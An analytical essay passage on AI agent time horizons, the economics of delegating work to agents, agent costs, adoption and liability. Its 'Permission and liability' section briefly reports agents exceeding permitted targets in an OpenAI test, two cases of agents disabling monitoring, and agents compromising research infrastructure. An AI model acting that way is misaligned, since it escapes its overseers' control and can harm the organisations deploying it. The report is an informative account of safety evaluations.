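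At the recent pace, horizons would double about three more times in the next year. They have already doubled at least 14 times since 2019, so this would be a modest extension of an established trend. Two more years at that pace would bring nearly seven doublings and take horizons past a working year. That also depends on developers replacing the cheap gains from reinforcement learning, whether through better pretraining, research by agents or much more money.

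### Starting from twelve minutes

Agents look much less advanced on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate. Naam estimates that the 80% success horizon on these tasks is about 12 minutes. An eight-hour day is 40 times as long, or 5.3 doublings. If this horizon grows as fast as the ones METR measures, it will reach a full day in 19 months (June 2028) at the faster pace or 37 months (December 2029) at the slower one.

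The 40-hour and 12-minute starting points can't be compared directly, because they differ in both the tasks and the success rate. The 40 hours is a 50% horizon on METR's self-contained tasks, while the 12 minutes is an 80% horizon on the requests researchers typed into Codex. The 200-fold gap therefore doesn't measure how much benchmarks exaggerate. For the same reason, the two sets of dates don't contradict each other. An agent in 2027 could have a 50% chance of finishing a month-long benchmark task and still be unreliable at a day of ordinary work.

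The pace is even less certain than the starting point. OpenAI's success rates for March and October imply that its internal 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in about nine months. But the 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter over the same period, and at that pace it would take most of a decade to reach a full day. Faisal reports Naam's estimate that the gap between benchmarks and real work has roughly tripled since June. If he is right, projecting growth from 12 minutes at METR's pace is far too optimistic.

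If delegated work has the same easy stretch below 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks, the 80% horizon could rise quickly to half an hour and then more slowly. Even if it reached half an hour immediately, the remaining four doublings would take 14 months at the faster pace or 28 months at the slower one.

There is also a reason to expect agents' performance on real work to catch up with their benchmark results. METR times newcomers, who are at a large disadvantage on short tasks because they have to learn the system first. Suppose learning it takes ten hours. A job that takes an experienced employee one hour then takes a newcomer 11 hours, but a job that takes the employee 167 hours takes the newcomer 177, which is only 6% longer. If this disadvantage explains much of the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work, the gap should shrink as agents take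 on longer jobs. The ten hours is an invented figure, though, and some systems take years to learn.

The other main obstacle, the lack of an automatic checker for work that calls for judgement, won't shrink by itself. METR's trend is therefore most likely to carry over to software with good tests and least likely to carry over to work where someone must decide what a good result would be.

### Does delegation pay?

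An agent can be worth using even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Take a three-hour task at OpenAI's October success rate of 46%. The employee spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed:

- If she delegates, she spends half an hour checking, plus three hours in the 54% of cases that fail. That averages 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours.
- If she doesn't delegate, she spends three hours.

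Delegating saves her 0.88 hours on average, or 29% of the task. On a six-hour task with a 35% success rate and an hour of checking, it saves an average of 1.1 hours, which is more time but a smaller share of the task (18%).

This calculation underestimates the time agents save in one respect, because a failed attempt may need only a small correction. If 20 minutes of help could fix half of the failures, the average saving on the three-hour task would rise from 0.88 hours to 1.6.

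It is much too kind in another, because it assumes that she catches every failure. The next table shows the average saving, in hours, when she misses some of them. The cost of a missed failure includes eventually redoing the task:

| Cost of each missed failure | Misses none | Misses 5% | Misses 10% | Misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 20 hours | 0.88 | 0.42 | −0.04 | −0.96 |
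| 100 hours | 0.88 | −1.74 | −4.36 | −9.60 |

If each missed failure loses 20 hours, she can miss almost one failure in ten and still save time by delegating. At 100 hours, the limit falls below one in fifty. People also leave hidden mistakes in their own work, so the agent's missed failures should be compared with her usual error rate. Even so, how well she checks the work can matter more than how often the agent succeeds.

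Checking an agent's work well may require the expertise that the company hoped to do without. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent and spotted a physically invalid calculation in its code. The code had passed its numerical tests, so a reviewer who relied on them would have accepted it.

Better agents could make reviewers careless. Suppose the success rate on the three-hour task rises to 80%, and the employee, who now rarely finds anything wrong, starts missing 30% of failures instead of 10%. If each missed failure wastes 20 hours, delegation goes from saving nothing to saving 0.88 hours per task. But the share of tasks with a missed failure also rises, from 5.4% to 6%, so customers receive slightly more faulty work even though the company saves time on average.

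### The bill for the agent

The calculation so far has left out the cost of the agent. If the employee's time costs $100 an hour, saving 0.88 hours is worth $88, so each attempt, successful or not, has to cost less than that. A 200-round job on Claude Fable 5.2 could be worth running with caching, when the input costs around $6, but not without it, when the input costs $160.

Costs per task can fall as models get faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol on the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0 and gets a higher score. But when agents get cheaper, people also run more of them. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day in August, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

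Over 250 working days, those amounts come to $150,000, $1.75 million and $5.75 million a year. The August figures are at customer prices. Running its own models presumably costs OpenAI less, but an ordinary company would pay the full price. It might spend $150,000 a year to double the output of an expert programmer, but few of its other employees produce enough to justify that expense. Heavy use at OpenAI is therefore good evidence that agents are worth their cost there, but only weak evidence that they are worth it elsewhere.

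### What customers have done so far

Some organisations already act on the belief that building software with agents is cheaper than buying it. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents.

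A skipped purchase could be anything from a $10 subscription to a million-dollar contract, and the survey doesn't establish how much spending the agents displaced or whether the home-made tools worked. But in the wider market, purchased software gained a larger share of US investment, and tracked installations of commercial programs grew. Malo and colleagues conclude that the ability to build software has grown without, so far, a broad change in what people buy.

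Part of the reason is that writing a program is only one of its costs. Malo and colleagues' formula for building software also includes verifying it, moving data into it, hosting it, maintaining it and paying for its failures. Better agents may well make the writing cheaper, but evidence is needed on whether they reduce the other costs. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper suggest that the benefits shrink between writing code and getting software released and used. Developers who used AI tools increased their code contributions more than their finished releases, and app marketplaces gained many new programs without a matching rise in use.

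This pattern is expected if agents improve faster than organisations adapt, but it would look much the same if customers never switched. A company would also have answered "yes" to McKinsey if it built a tool this year and then dropped it next year because nobody maintained it.

### Permission and liability

Liability can cancel the saving even when an agent almost never fails badly. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 claim costs $100 per task on average, which is more than the $88 the employee saved. An error in a tax return or a medical record could lead to a lawsuit, while an error in an internal chart would at worst cause embarrassment in a meeting. Two offices with the same agent and the same success rate may therefore reasonably make opposite decisions about whether to use it.

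When an agent causes harm, the company using it will often have to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling was on a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but few managers would want to try the same defence with an agent that can move money. AI companies or insurers could take on some of this risk, but to price it they would need to know how often agents cause serious harm per task, and nobody publishes that rate.

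Developers are also working on the behaviour that worries managers. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face attack, its worst known failure. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The two October cases in which agents disabled monitoring involved a different kind of overreach, so a perfect score on this one test isn't enough to decide how much access an agent should have.

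AI companies have shown that they will restrict agents when something goes badly wrong. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and limited the model to more secure systems. In the reinforcement-learning jobs OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class work fell by another 59% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

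Similarly, if a government or company restricts the deployment of one kind of agent, people may move the work to a kind the rule doesn't cover. The restriction would still be useful if the second kind were safer, but the total amount of delegated work might hardly change.

Some of the people building agents want stronger limits. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The company favours a legal duty to track progress towards AI that improves itself. Such rules would most directly affect the development of new models, and might leave a law firm free to use existing ones. So governments could slow the growth of time horizons without doing much to stop companies from delegating more work to agents.

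### Coding, office work and agents left alone

The five premises have different consequences for different uses:

| Premise | Coding | Other office work | Unsupervised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long horizons | Agents can already attempt whole features and small projects | Applies mainly to jobs with a written brief and a checkable result | A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs that nobody checks |
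| Continued growth | Month-long tasks between mid-2027 and early 2028 | Longer jobs too, but at a pace nobody has measured well | Day-long jobs at 80% success in mid-2028 or later |
| Carry-over to real work | Best where a project has good tests | Depends on how much staff knowledge a company writes down | Worst, because nobody is there to supply what the instructions left out |
| Delegation pays | Usually, because tests make checking cheap | When an expert can check the work much faster than she could do it | Only if hidden failures are very rare or cheap to repair |
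| Permission | Mostly a manager's decision | Slower where mistakes lead to legal claims | Depends on what the agent can access |

For coding, all five premises are at least partly true, and a return to the slower growth rate would delay month-long tasks by only about seven months. A company doesn't have to wait for an 80% horizon of a full day, because its programmers can run the tests, reject bad work and try again. The most likely obstacle is review. If agents produce five times as much code and each programmer can check only twice as much as before, the company must either leave some code unused or accept code that nobody has read.

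In other offices, the order in which agents take over tasks may have little to do with how long the tasks take. An agent might take over a two-week analysis with a clear brief before it can take over a ten-minute decision about which customer to call first. A company can speed up the process by writing down its standards and the reasons for past decisions, which would also help new employees. A manager would learn little about that progress from time horizons measured on software tasks, and more from giving an agent 50 of last year's finished jobs and having the people who did them compare its results with their own.

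Unsupervised use depends least on longer time horizons, because what an agent can access matters more than how long its tasks are. A company should be slow to let an agent pay suppliers without supervision, even if each payment would take a person only two minutes. With 10,000 payments a month and one serious error in every 1,000, the company would have ten serious errors a month to find and reverse. Extending the agent's time horizon to a working year wouldn't reduce that number unless the agent also became more reliable at two-minute tasks.
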